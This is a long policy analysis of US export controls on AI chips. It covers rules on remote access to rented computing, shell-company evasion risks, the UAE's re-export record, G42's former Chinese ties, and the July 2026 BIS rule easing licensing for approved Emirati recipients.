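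Suppose a young Singaporean company with a local director rents 1,500 H100s in Malaysia and passes the access on to an AI developer in Hangzhou. Nvidia may know which data center has the servers, but it has no dealings with the tenant. The data center operator knows the tenant, whose company records show a Singaporean owner, but only the tenant knows who logs in.

The operator can look for better evidence than company records. Latham & Watkins recommends checking where users connect from, controlling who has accounts, and logging their activity. An engineer in Hangzhou can get around the first check by connecting through a computer in Singapore. Inventing a plausible business that needs 1,500 H100s is harder, so the operator may learn more by asking what the chips are for and who is paying.

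Several shell companies can also split an order. Five tenants with 300 H100s each have 4.7 million TPP apiece, well below the threshold, and 23.7 million together. The operator should add these up if it knows that the tenants serve the same Chinese company, but the order is split to hide that connection from the operator.

Using a shell company does not make the rental legal, because the control covers indirect access. But a deceived operator, like a deceived distributor, probably lacks the knowledge that would make it liable. A distributor can't recall a server once it is in Shenzhen, whereas an operator deals with the tenant for as long as the rental lasts, so it can keep checking who the real user is and switch off the service when it finds out.

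Section 744.24 has the same gap as the headquarters test. Chinese founders whose company is genuinely based in Singapore can rent any number of chips without deceiving anyone.

### What operators may object to

Operators can comment until January 19, 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing services. Morrison Foerster advises them that the threshold and the method of adding up sites are key issues to raise.

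Both create practical problems. An operator has to identify the ultimate parent of every sizable customer, and check again when a customer changes owners. If it separates its Chinese customers from the others, chips may sit idle in one part of the data center while customers wait in the other. An operator that misjudges whether two sites are linked could break the law unintentionally. Customers may also object, because the surest way to verify the recommender exemption is to inspect what they are running.

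American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls Balancing National Security and AI Innovation* argued that earlier proposals in Congress would probably limit innovation and AI development in the United States. This objection is weaker against § 744.24 than against a general ban on foreign access. The rule does not restrict non-Chinese customers, small Chinese customers or recommender systems, so most of the lost business would come from large Chinese AI developers, the customers BIS intends to stop.

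### The Remote Access Security Act

Since 2024, Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could regulate remote access directly, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Latham & Watkins points out that the bill would restrict no one until BIS wrote rules stating which items and users need a license.

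The bill's definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis" where the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Including negligence could matter for shell tenants, because Section 744.24 depends on knowledge, and the bill would let BIS write a stricter rule that covers carelessness.

The Act would also help regulate chip rentals at data centers in the United States. Selling chips to a data center in Virginia is not an export, so § 744.24 appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents them there. The Act would also give BIS a clearer legal basis for regulating services that are already running. To regulate those now, BIS has to treat a change of customer as a transfer of the chips.

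The House passed a first version of the bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3519* (2025), in December 2025. It was still in the Banking Committee in March 2026.

By mid-November, only the House had passed the Act. The new rule may have made the Act seem less urgent. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, who had supported the Act, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

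## Why the UAE was seen as a weak point

American officials worried that traders could ship AI servers from the UAE's ports to China, or that data centers in the UAE could rent computing power to Chinese customers. None of the publicly known smuggling cases went through the UAE, but officials were suspicious because of its re-export trade, its record with other sensitive goods, its ties to China, and the number of chips it wanted to buy.

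### A country that sells on what it buys

In 2025 the UAE imported $577.6 billion of non-oil goods and re-exported $226 billion, according to Dubai Protocol's *UAE's non-oil foreign trade surpasses AED3.8 trillion for first time* (2026). Re-exports therefore equaled 39 percent of imports. Computers were among the leading imports.

Much of this trade goes through Jebel Ali in Dubai, the largest port in the Middle East. It handled the equivalent of 15.55 million twenty-foot containers in 2025, according to The Maritime Standard's *DP World reports record financial results for 2025*. Jafza, the free zone next to the port, has 11,000 businesses from 157 countries and handled AED713 billion (about $194 billion) in non-oil trade in 2024, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed highlights Jafza's significant contribution to Dubai's economy*.

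In a UAE free zone, a foreigner can own a trading company outright, bring in goods without paying customs duty, repack them and re-export them. Honest traders use these arrangements, but a smuggler can also register a company with a Dubai address, name it as the buyer and ship the goods on under new papers.

Trade statistics would be unlikely to reveal diverted servers. The $510 million in servers that prosecutors trace to China in the Super Micro case would be about 0.2 percent of the UAE's annual re-exports. However, not all of the UAE's trade could hide a server. Gold alone made up more than a third of non-oil trade in the first half of 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE non-oil foreign trade approaches AED2 Trillion in H1 2026*. China was the largest trading partner, at AED180.7 billion (about $49 billion) in those six months.

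Trade geography alone can't explain why Washington treated the UAE more strictly than Singapore. Singapore is also a major port with a large re-export business, yet exporters could ship chips there without a destination license until November 2026.

### The record with other goods

A. Q. Khan, a scientist who helped build Pakistan's nuclear program, sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Congressional Research Service names two Dubai companies that took part, SMB Computers and Gulf Technical Industries, whose role became public in 2004. In the best-known shipment, centrifuge parts went from a factory in Malaysia through Dubai to Libya. In 2006 the United States sanctioned another company, Mayrow General Trading, which had transshipped devices used to make roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan.

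Iran was a constant problem. It lies less than 30 miles from the UAE, and the Stimson Center's *Export Controls in the United Arab Emirates* describes how Emirati policy had to balance ties with Tehran against ties with Washington. Dubai trading companies were convenient fronts for Iranian buyers under an American embargo. A Senate statement in the Congressional Record (2008) named both the UAE and Britain as routes by which dual-use technology had reached Iran. Britain's inclusion suggests that a few cases of diversion do not by themselves make a country a weak point. How often diversion happens and what the government does about it matter more.

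In February 2007 the Bush administration threatened new restrictions when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggested, in *Country Group C* (2007), a new country group for "Destinations of Diversion Concern". According to Export Law Blog (2007), which guessed that the UAE was the main target, the criteria included the volume of transit trade, inadequate export controls and a demonstrated inability to control diversion. A month later, the blog relayed a Financial Times report that BIS would leave the UAE out, after the country had cooperated with Washington and drafted an export control law.

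BIS still had not assigned any countries to Group C when it extended the chip controls in October 2023, so it used the missile technology group and two others.

Russia became a further concern after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the United States cut off its supply of electronics. BIS has since put companies in the UAE on the Entity List for supplying Russia. Those listings are evidence of the trade, but they don't show how large it was. Many of the parts Russia needs for missiles and drones are small, cheap chips with ordinary civilian uses, and a trader can ship them by the box.

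### The UAE's export control law

The UAE published its law in September 2007, about seven months after the American threat. In Scoop's *Successful US-UAE Legal/Regulatory Workshop*, a 2007 cable from the American embassy in Abu Dhabi, an Emirati official explains that one part of the law deals with imports and exports in general and brings the separate emirates under federal rules. The other part covers the export, reexport, transit and transshipment of "strategic goods". The transit and transshipment rules matter most in a hub, because without them customs officers may have no power over goods that are only passing through.

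Enforcement took longer. According to an American cable published by WikiLeaks (2009), the cabinet-level committee in charge first met on May 10, 2009, about 20 months after the law was published. The UAE had not yet managed to expand its list of controlled goods beyond the 2007 version, and the executive committee meant to run the system was short of staff. In an April 2009 report for Congress, *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)*, Katzman (2009) still described export controls as lax, particularly in Dubai. In 2021 the UAE replaced the 2007 law with a new one on goods subject to non-proliferation controls.

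By July 2026, BIS had a much higher opinion of the UAE's export control system. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, it called the country "a regional leader" in controlling strategic trade. It also said it keeps an export control officer there who works with Emirati authorities to stop smugglers from exploiting the country's logistics network. BIS was explaining why it had just relaxed its restrictions, so it had a reason to praise the country. It gave no figures for inspections, seizures or prosecutions.

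BIS credited the Emirati system with covering military equipment, chemical and biological items, missile and nuclear technology, and "other sensitive items", but did not list AI chips. A country with a sound law on centrifuge parts can still let GPUs through if they are not on its control list. Malaysia addressed this gap in 2025 by requiring a permit for American AI chips.

Emirati officials point to their record of protecting American technology in other fields. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, written by American researchers who toured the country in late 2024, quotes one official who objected to being "grouped with our crazy neighbors" in D:4. The official cited cooperation with the United States on space and nuclear power, including a civil nuclear agreement signed in 2009. The complaint has some merit, but a nuclear plant is a single, closely watched project, and its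 good record is weak evidence about thousands of traders in a free zone.

### G42 and its Chinese partners

Concern about China centered on G42, the UAE's leading AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, was born in China and gave up American citizenship to become an Emirati. G42 built much of its computing infrastructure with equipment from Huawei, a Chinese technology company on the Entity List.

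In November 2023 The New York Times reported that American officials had been pressing G42 to cut ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and that the CIA had issued a classified report on Xiao. According to The Decoder, the CIA director and the commerce secretary were among the officials who led the talks, and sanctions had come up. It also said the CIA's conclusions about Xiao are not public. The Wire China reported a concern that China might obtain sensitive technology through G42, and found further links between the company and Chinese technology firms in corporate records.

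On January 3, 2024, Representative Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to the commerce secretary. He asked her to consider G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates for the Entity List. His letter made several distinct charges:

- Xiao was affiliated with a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported China's military-civil fusion and human rights abuses.
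- Xiao had held leadership positions at a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati company that developed spyware. Gallagher called DarkMatter a corporate affiliate of G42.
- G42 worked with two blacklisted Chinese companies, Huawei and the genetics firm BGI.
- Huawei could get advanced hardware or cloud computing through partners like G42.

The last charge anticipated the remote access rule by almost three years. Gallagher also wrote that American hardware and software were "at significant risk for diversion" to G42's affiliates in China. He gave reasons to expect diversion but identified no chip shipments that had gone to China. The committee based part of its case on documents it did not publish.

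Eight days later, G42 rejected the allegations about the Chinese government and its "military industrial complex", according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). BIS did not put G42 on the Entity List.

A second letter followed in July 2024, after Microsoft had agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42. The chairmen of the Select Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) told the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, "including ones working to evade U.S. sanctions and export controls". They asked for a formal intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and military before any sensitive technology went to the company. They wanted the assessment to cover research and engineering know-how as well as hardware. The request was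 more measured than Gallagher's, and it implied that Congress did not know how extensive the ties were.

### What G42 gave up

A month before Gallagher's letter, G42 had announced that it would drop Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times, as Fortune (2023) reported. A senior G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had sold its stakes in the Chinese technology companies ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. In February 2024, G42's investment fund said that it had sold all its Chinese holdings. Gallagher welcomed the sale.

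G42 also told the researchers that it had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, though one representative admitted that much of it had already lost a lot of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. That is better evidence than G42's word alone, but Microsoft was seeking approval to send chips to G42. The UAE government also paid travel costs for some of the researchers' delegation, though it did not pay for the research or the writing.

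NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report, reports that in 2023 the CIA sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to judge whether Sheikh Tahnoon could be trusted with advanced AI technology. When American intelligence found possible problems with G42's Chinese links, Gannon hinted at them so that the Emiratis could fix them. The hints may well have got Huawei's equipment removed sooner. They also made the assessment less reliable, because a company that hears about each suspicion can fix the visible problem without changing anything else.

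The CSIS researchers had other doubts. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. If so, the stakes remained in Emirati hands, which undermines the claim of a clean break. This matters less for chip diversion, because a minority stake in ByteDance gives the shareholder no means of sending it servers. Huawei equipment inside a data center was a more direct risk, since it could give a Chinese supplier access to the systems around the chips.

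They also thought it strange that China had not publicly objected to the removal of Huawei's equipment, and suggested that the two countries might have a quiet agreement. China's silence is weak evidence of one, since China may have preferred not to quarrel with a large trading partner, especially while Huawei was still trying to win back Emirati customers.

The connection through e&, a state-owned telecom company, is more substantial. In February 2024, e& signed an agreement with Huawei to make its networks, including its data centers, more energy-efficient. It also owned 40 percent of Khazna, the company that builds Microsoft's data centers in the UAE, and G42 owned the rest. These ties show why a promise from G42 alone did not settle the matter, although they don't show that Huawei equipment was located near Nvidia chips. The researchers wrote that American officials should ask what the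 government was doing about companies "other than G42".

### Missiles, a base and 5G

The most serious public allegation came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of air-to-air missiles. The report cited two sources for the transfer to Huawei, according to Middle East Eye. G42 had issued a general denial of links to the Chinese military in January 2024, before this report. The alleged transfer took place before G42 broke with Huawei and did not involve AI chips.

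The following month, Middle East Eye reported an American intelligence assessment that the UAE had hosted the Chinese military at a base. One former senior official told the outlet they did not think the UAE would be loyal to the United States. As with the missile report, outsiders cannot examine the intelligence.

The UAE has other public military ties to China. In July 2024 the Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang, where Chinese pilots may have learned about Western aircraft, according to CSIS. Two months later the United States named the UAE a "major defense partner". C4ISRNET's *F-35 fighters, 5G networks* describes an earlier conflict over Huawei's role in the Emirati 5G network, which troubled Washington while it was considering selling the UAE F-35 fighters. The article also mentions a joint UAE-China laboratory that showed drones developed with Norinco, a Chinese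 arms maker.

The UAE openly wanted good relations with both the United States and China. Officials told CSIS researchers that they were decoupling from China in AI, but one government strategist called a complete break "anathema". One of the researchers, Adamson (2025), was not fully reassured. In *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy*, Adamson pointed out that a delegation of 140 senior Emiratis had visited China in February 2025 to discuss investment, including in emerging technologies. The delegation included Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund that owns part of G42.

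Japan and Germany trade with China and still guard American chips. In the UAE, however, the man who runs national security also chairs G42, the company buying the chips. The government can prosecute a private trader in Dubai who breaks the rules, but Emirati export control law would offer little protection if G42 broke them with its chairman's approval. G42's ties to the state also give Washington some leverage, because it can press a government far more easily than a shell company.

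### Clusters large enough to matter

The scale of the UAE's plans made these worries more serious. In late 2024, G42 and Khazna were building three data centers for Microsoft with a combined capacity of 160 megawatts, enough for 80,000 to 90,000 H100s by the CSIS researchers' figures. G42 executives told the researchers they hoped to build about 5 gigawatts of capacity in the UAE, roughly 30 times as much.

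That ambition became an official project in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) reports that a preliminary agreement would have let the UAE import up to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and 400,000 to American companies operating in the UAE. CEPA, a Washington think tank, estimated that the planned 5-gigawatt campus could power 2.5 million Blackwells.

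Epoch AI's conversion rate of about 2.5 H100s per Blackwell gives a sense of the scale:

500,000 × 2.5 = 1.25 million H100-equivalents a year,

which is nearly twice its median estimate of everything smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The full campus would come to

2,500,000 × 2.5 = 6.25 million H100-equivalents,

more than three times China's total stock of about 1.86 million at the end of 2025. Even if the campus held only H100s, at the density of Microsoft's sites, the number would be 2.5 to 3 million.

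A small share of such a campus would be a large gain for China. If Chinese customers rented a tenth of it, they could use 250,000 to 625,000 H100-equivalents without moving any servers. The upper figure is close to Epoch's estimate for two years of smuggling.

Large data centers also hold valuable AI models. The CSIS researchers thought security at the one Emirati site they toured was typical of American commercial data centers, and that this level of security might not stop a foreign intelligence service. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the trained model without needing the chips used to train it. The same risk exists at a data center in Virginia, but the American government has more power there to investigate and to demand better security.

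Most of these chips were only planned, and American companies were to get four fifths of the annual allotment. That limits how much G42 could have rented out on its own, but it doesn't remove the risk. American cloud companies also have Chinese customers, and until November 2026 the general rules rarely stopped those customers from renting chips abroad.

### From a missile list to slow approvals

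BIS announced the license requirement for D:4 countries, including the UAE, in October 2023. The public learned of the dispute over G42's Chinese ties several weeks later, so the accusations against G42 cannot have been the requirement's formal ground, although officials were already discussing them with the Emiratis. BIS did not make a specific case against the UAE.

The ties to China mattered more once companies started applying for export licenses. BIS's official policy was to presume approval for sales to Emirati buyers, but it did not approve advanced chips for a site that Microsoft operated in the UAE until September 2024. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the next big step came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorized 35,000 Blackwells for G42 and the Saudi company Humain. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year,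 and only a "first batch" had reached it by the time the rules changed in July 2026.

Security was only one reason for the delay. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department also held out for the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges, while State Department officials and members of Congress worried about China. Because some of the delay came from bargaining and bureaucratic infighting, its length is a poor measure of how dangerous U.S. officials thought the sales were.

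Emirati officials told the CSIS researchers that they accepted the reasons for the controls but did not know what they had to do to get better treatment. One said that American rules were clear for individual companies but not for countries, which made the Emirati government reluctant to cut more ties with China. G42 executives complained that the cost of compliance was driving customers to less restricted competitors. Huawei was telling Emirati officials that the delays proved the United States was an unreliable supplier. These complaints served the UAE's interests, but the United States had in fact published no list of steps that would move a country out of D:4.

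### Small parts and large servers

The UAE's record with centrifuge parts, bomb components and electronics may not predict what will happen to AI chips, which should be easier to track. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and costs roughly $280,000. It draws up to 10 kilowatts, so a buyer of thousands of servers needs a building with a very large power supply. One company, Nvidia, designs most of the chips, and a few manufacturers build them into servers. A trader in small electronic parts, by contrast, can buy from hundreds of distributors and needs only a storeroom.

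Most of the chips in the UAE's largest planned purchases would go to a few well-known operators. One of them, Khazna, had 24 data centers in late 2024. An official can visit all of them and would easily notice a missing hall of servers, but nobody can inspect every trading company at Jebel Ali.

The Southeast Asian cases show the limits of this argument. Smugglers there allegedly moved hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of heavy, expensive servers, and the servers' size did little to prevent this once the seller believed the paperwork.

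The risk of diversion therefore depends on the kind of buyer. G42 has known premises, and its entire business plan depends on getting more American chips, so it would lose far more by being caught than it could earn from diverting a few thousand servers. A trading company registered in a free zone last month has almost nothing to lose. Dubai's record is a good reason to watch such trading companies closely, but it is weak evidence about G42, Microsoft or any other operator of a large data center.

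The record is also a poor guide to the risk of remote access, which requires no trader, port or false customs papers. That risk depends more on whom the operator accepts as customers and whether it answers honestly when asked about them, so G42's past work with Huawei is relevant, unlike the Khan network. Concern about physical diversion supports license checks on unknown buyers, while concern about remote access supports audits of who uses the chips.

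A small leak of nuclear technology can also do far more harm than a small leak of chips, because a few crates of centrifuge parts might advance a weapons program by years.

### Evidence about AI chips in the UAE

There is little direct evidence on whether AI chips have been diverted through the UAE. Neither C4ADS nor Epoch AI has published a documented case, but neither has ruled it out.

The lack of diversion cases is less reassuring because the UAE has had few chips that could be diverted. Buyers could import H100s without a destination license until November 2023, but after that slow approvals kept licensed deliveries small. G42 regained license-free access only in July 2026, so its conduct with large numbers of chips has barely been tested.

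The closest thing to an independent inspection is a tour CSIS researchers took of a single 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. They found no evidence against the companies' security claims but wrote that they could not fully verify them. G42 gave them documents describing its controls, including checks on customers, particularly those training advanced models. The researchers did not audit the customer list, so their visit is better evidence that the building was secure than that no Chinese company was using the chips inside.

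## How the UAE became an approved destination

The UAE gained access to AI chips in stages, over a little more than two years. G42 gave up Chinese suppliers and accepted American oversight, and the Emirati government promised large investments in the United States. In exchange, Washington first granted individual licenses and then, in July 2026, let a short list of recipients buy chips without individual licenses. G42 is on that list until April 2027.

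### Microsoft's agreement with G42

In April 2024, a few months after G42 promised to drop Chinese hardware, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. According to Microsoft (2024), its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, and G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's Azure cloud.

The deal came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite the name, the agreement is between Microsoft and G42, which drafted it in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. In a later account, Microsoft says it is binding and requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards in areas including cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and checks on customers' identity. Microsoft also showed the draft to members of both parties in Congress and changed it in response to their comments.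 The agreement gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used the technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

A contract between two companies is a weak tool for a government. If G42 broke the terms, Microsoft would have to act against a company it partly owns, in a market where it plans to spend billions. BIS had more direct power through export licenses, because it could attach conditions to one license and refuse the next.

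Microsoft was among the first to get such licenses. Under the Biden administration, it built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE. In September 2025, two months before G42's approval, the Trump administration licensed Microsoft for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Epoch AI counts an A100 as just under a third of an H100, so the two amounts are roughly 7,000 and 19,000 H100-equivalents.

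### The May 2025 framework

The United States and the UAE announced a framework for cooperation on AI when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Besides the reported allotment of up to 500,000 chips a year, the framework included a 1-gigawatt data center as part of the planned 5-gigawatt campus, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

The UAE offered security promises and money. According to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion of US technology". The Cipher Brief quoted a White House statement that the UAE had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion". Neither phrase specifies what G42 or the Emirati government would have to do.

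The UAE promised to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure, and it reaffirmed this in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). In a statement in Oneindia's *UAE G42 Receives US Approval For Advanced AI Chips*, G42 went further, promising that everything built in the UAE would be "matched exactly" in the United States. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* puts the country's total commitment to the partnership at $1.4 trillion. Investing in American data centers gives the UAE more to lose in a dispute with Washington, but it doesn't make a server in Abu Dhabi harder to divert.

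Exports under the framework still required licenses, which were slow to come. Middle East Eye, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials were still weighing whether to sell directly to G42. An alternative was to send the chips only to American companies operating in the UAE, which were already due to receive four fifths of them.

### What 35,000 GB300s amount to

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to directly buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" Blackwell chips (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that each company could buy that many, though the department's statement could be read as setting a combined limit.

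The department specified GB300s, a later Blackwell product than the B200. Epoch AI counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s. Assuming that a GB300 is a single chip with about the same 8-bit speed, each company's allotment is

35,000 × 2.5 = 87,500 H100-equivalents.

This total counts each GB300 as a single chip, but Nvidia also uses the name for a module that combines two Blackwell chips with a central processor. If the department was counting modules, the total doubles to 175,000. The lower figure is more likely because the department wrote "chips".

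G42's allotment of 87,500 roughly equals the capacity of the three data centers it was building for Microsoft in 2024, and is 13 percent of Epoch's median estimate of how many chips smugglers brought into China in two years. It is small compared with the planned campus. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt of capacity takes roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would use about 70 of the campus's planned 5,000 megawatts.

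The approval required G42 and Humain to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about these requirements when the department announced the approval, which suggests that some details were unsettled. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute urged the department to publish the requirements, arguing that chipmakers and data center operators needed to know them before investing. The first chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy.

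### What the July 2026 rule changed

On July 10, 2026, BIS removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 (missile concerns) and added it to Country Group A:5.

Much of the change was unrelated to AI. Leaving the D groups makes more license exceptions available for goods such as drones. Under the old rules, according to the Federal Register, a company could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile technology controls at an Emirati trade fair. Countries in A:5 normally also qualify for Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an exception that lets sellers ship many sensitive goods, including some military items and commercial satellites, without individual licenses.

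On its own, the move would have ended the license requirement for AI chips across the UAE. At the time, BIS was enforcing its destination license requirement only for countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that were not also in A:5. The rule therefore states that BIS will "continue enforcing" the requirement in the UAE unless the final consignee and all end users are on a new list of approved recipients, Supplement No. 8. BIS also limited STA in the UAE to recipients on the list.

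| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license? | STA for other sensitive goods? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX | No, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications | No | – |
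| All others, including state-owned companies | No | No | – |

Reports that the UAE as a whole can now buy AI chips without a license are therefore wrong. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects press coverage on this point. A trading company in a Dubai free zone still needs a license for even one server, as does a state oil company or a ministry contractor. The rule made little difference to chip purchases by the dealers who caused most of the earlier worry about the UAE.

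Only the final consignee and the end users have to be on the list, so an unlisted trader can still buy the servers or handle them on the way. A dishonest trader could name Core42 as the end user and send the servers elsewhere, much as smugglers in Southeast Asia allegedly did with other local companies. Such a scheme should be easier to catch in the UAE, because the list is short and a seller can ask Core42 whether it placed the order.

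It is also unclear how much of G42 the approval covers. The rule extends each American company's approval to its subsidiaries. G42's entry names one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 has its own entry, but no general clause covers the rest of the group. A cautious exporter would want to know which G42 company will own and run the servers.

BIS expected the rule to cut license applications by about 50 a year, saving $950 in paperwork costs. These figures are a poor measure of the rule's importance, because one application can cover thousands of chips.

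### How other companies can join the list

A company that wants to be added to Supplement No. 8 asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS has another five days to notify the company. The decision depends on American security and foreign policy interests, including how well the applicant can comply with the rules and whether it has done so before.

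Thirty days is quick for a decision that could replace years of individual licenses. It may be enough time to review a well-known cloud company, but it is little time to establish who owns an unfamiliar investment group and whom it serves. The procedure also does not require the Commerce Secretary to consult the Defense or Energy departments, which normally help review license applications.

Licensing allows BIS to review each large sale, but approval under Supplement No. 8 covers every later purchase, and the rule doesn't limit the number of chips. G42, previously capped at 35,000 GB300s, can now buy chips without a cap in the regulation, at least until April 2027.

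### G42's deadline

Approval for G42 and Core42 ends automatically on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says the two companies will have to apply for continued approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. Some summaries give the wrong end date; *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues, gives it as April 10.

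Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define what it means to become a US company. It could mean incorporating in Delaware, moving the headquarters, selling a majority of the shares to Americans, or some combination of these. A Delaware address would add little security if the same people ran the company from Abu Dhabi. An American majority owner could replace the management and would face American courts if the company broke the rules. But the chips would stay in the UAE, and the owner would still have to find out who was using them.

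G42 appears to be considering the more demanding option. The Jerusalem Post, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in July that G42 planned to become an American company owned mainly by American investors. TNW relays a later Bloomberg report that executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, and that they might instead create a new company in the United States, but had made no final decision. G42 declined to comment. Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati state fund Mubadala already own shares in G42.

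The deadline gives Washington leverage, because G42 cannot easily finance a campus of several gigawatts if its chip supply may stop in a few months. But that leverage covers only future deliveries. The rule does not require G42 to return or switch off chips it has received by April 2027, so the company also has a reason to buy as many as it can before then.

### Safeguards at Emirati sites

G42 runs its controlled American chips in what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). G42 lists the main controls:

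- limits on who can enter the site and log in to the systems
- screening of staff
- continuous monitoring and logging
- separation of the regulated systems from others

The controls follow principles from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security measures for its own information systems. A G42 release carried by Medianet (2025) describes the RTE as "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. In April 2026 the State Department called it "already operational", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

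In early 2026, G42 announced a second layer, the Assurance Compute Framework. It is meant to give a "common operating picture", a continuous record of where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. G42 also plans to use cryptography to track the work done on its clusters, down to individual tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. According to TNW, Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, told a congressional hearing in February that the system would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules.

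This second layer may not be finished. G42's announcement mostly describes what it intends to build, and in April the State Department still described G42 and its American partners as "exploring" the common operating picture. The UAE Embassy calls it a pilot but describes tracking every token as if it were already routine. Even a complete record of tokens would show only how much work an account had ordered, so G42 also has to know which customer is behind each account.

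Public documents do not make clear who checks compliance. The Commerce Department promised that BIS would monitor it "on an ongoing basis", and BIS has an export control officer in the UAE. Microsoft also has audit rights. But neither the department's statement nor G42's announcement of the framework names an independent auditor.

The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal is the Commerce-approved security consultant for a supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university, according to the firm's 2026 paper *Verifying the Stack*. The paper describes G42's system as a second successful model but names no such consultant for it. It discloses that its authors helped design the RTE while working for another firm, and that they have an interest in the third-party checks they recommend.

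Alvarez & Marsal cites two AI models, Jais 2 and Med42, as evidence that G42's framework works. Both came out before G42 announced the framework, Med42 by more than two years. Training a good model under tight security also shows only that the security did not hinder the training. It does not show that the security would catch a Chinese company using a front company. BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads* notes that there are no independent, standardized public results on how well G42's access controls work or how complete its logs are.

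The July rule may also have weakened the legal basis for the safeguards. The chips approved in November 2025 came with license conditions, which BIS can enforce. Supplement No. 8 lists no security conditions for chips that G42 buys without a license. Helberg has called the common operating picture "a voluntary framework". The governments may have agreed on binding terms elsewhere, but in the published rule, G42's main incentive to keep its promises is that the approval expires and BIS could decline to renew it.

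### Objections in Congress

Democrats in Congress opposed the easing from the start. In May 2025 a group of senators including Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer called the Gulf deals "a breathtaking rollback of export control restrictions", according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE Saudis* (2025). The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026) reports that Warren introduced a resolution in February 2026 condemning the chip sales to the UAE and calling for their reversal.

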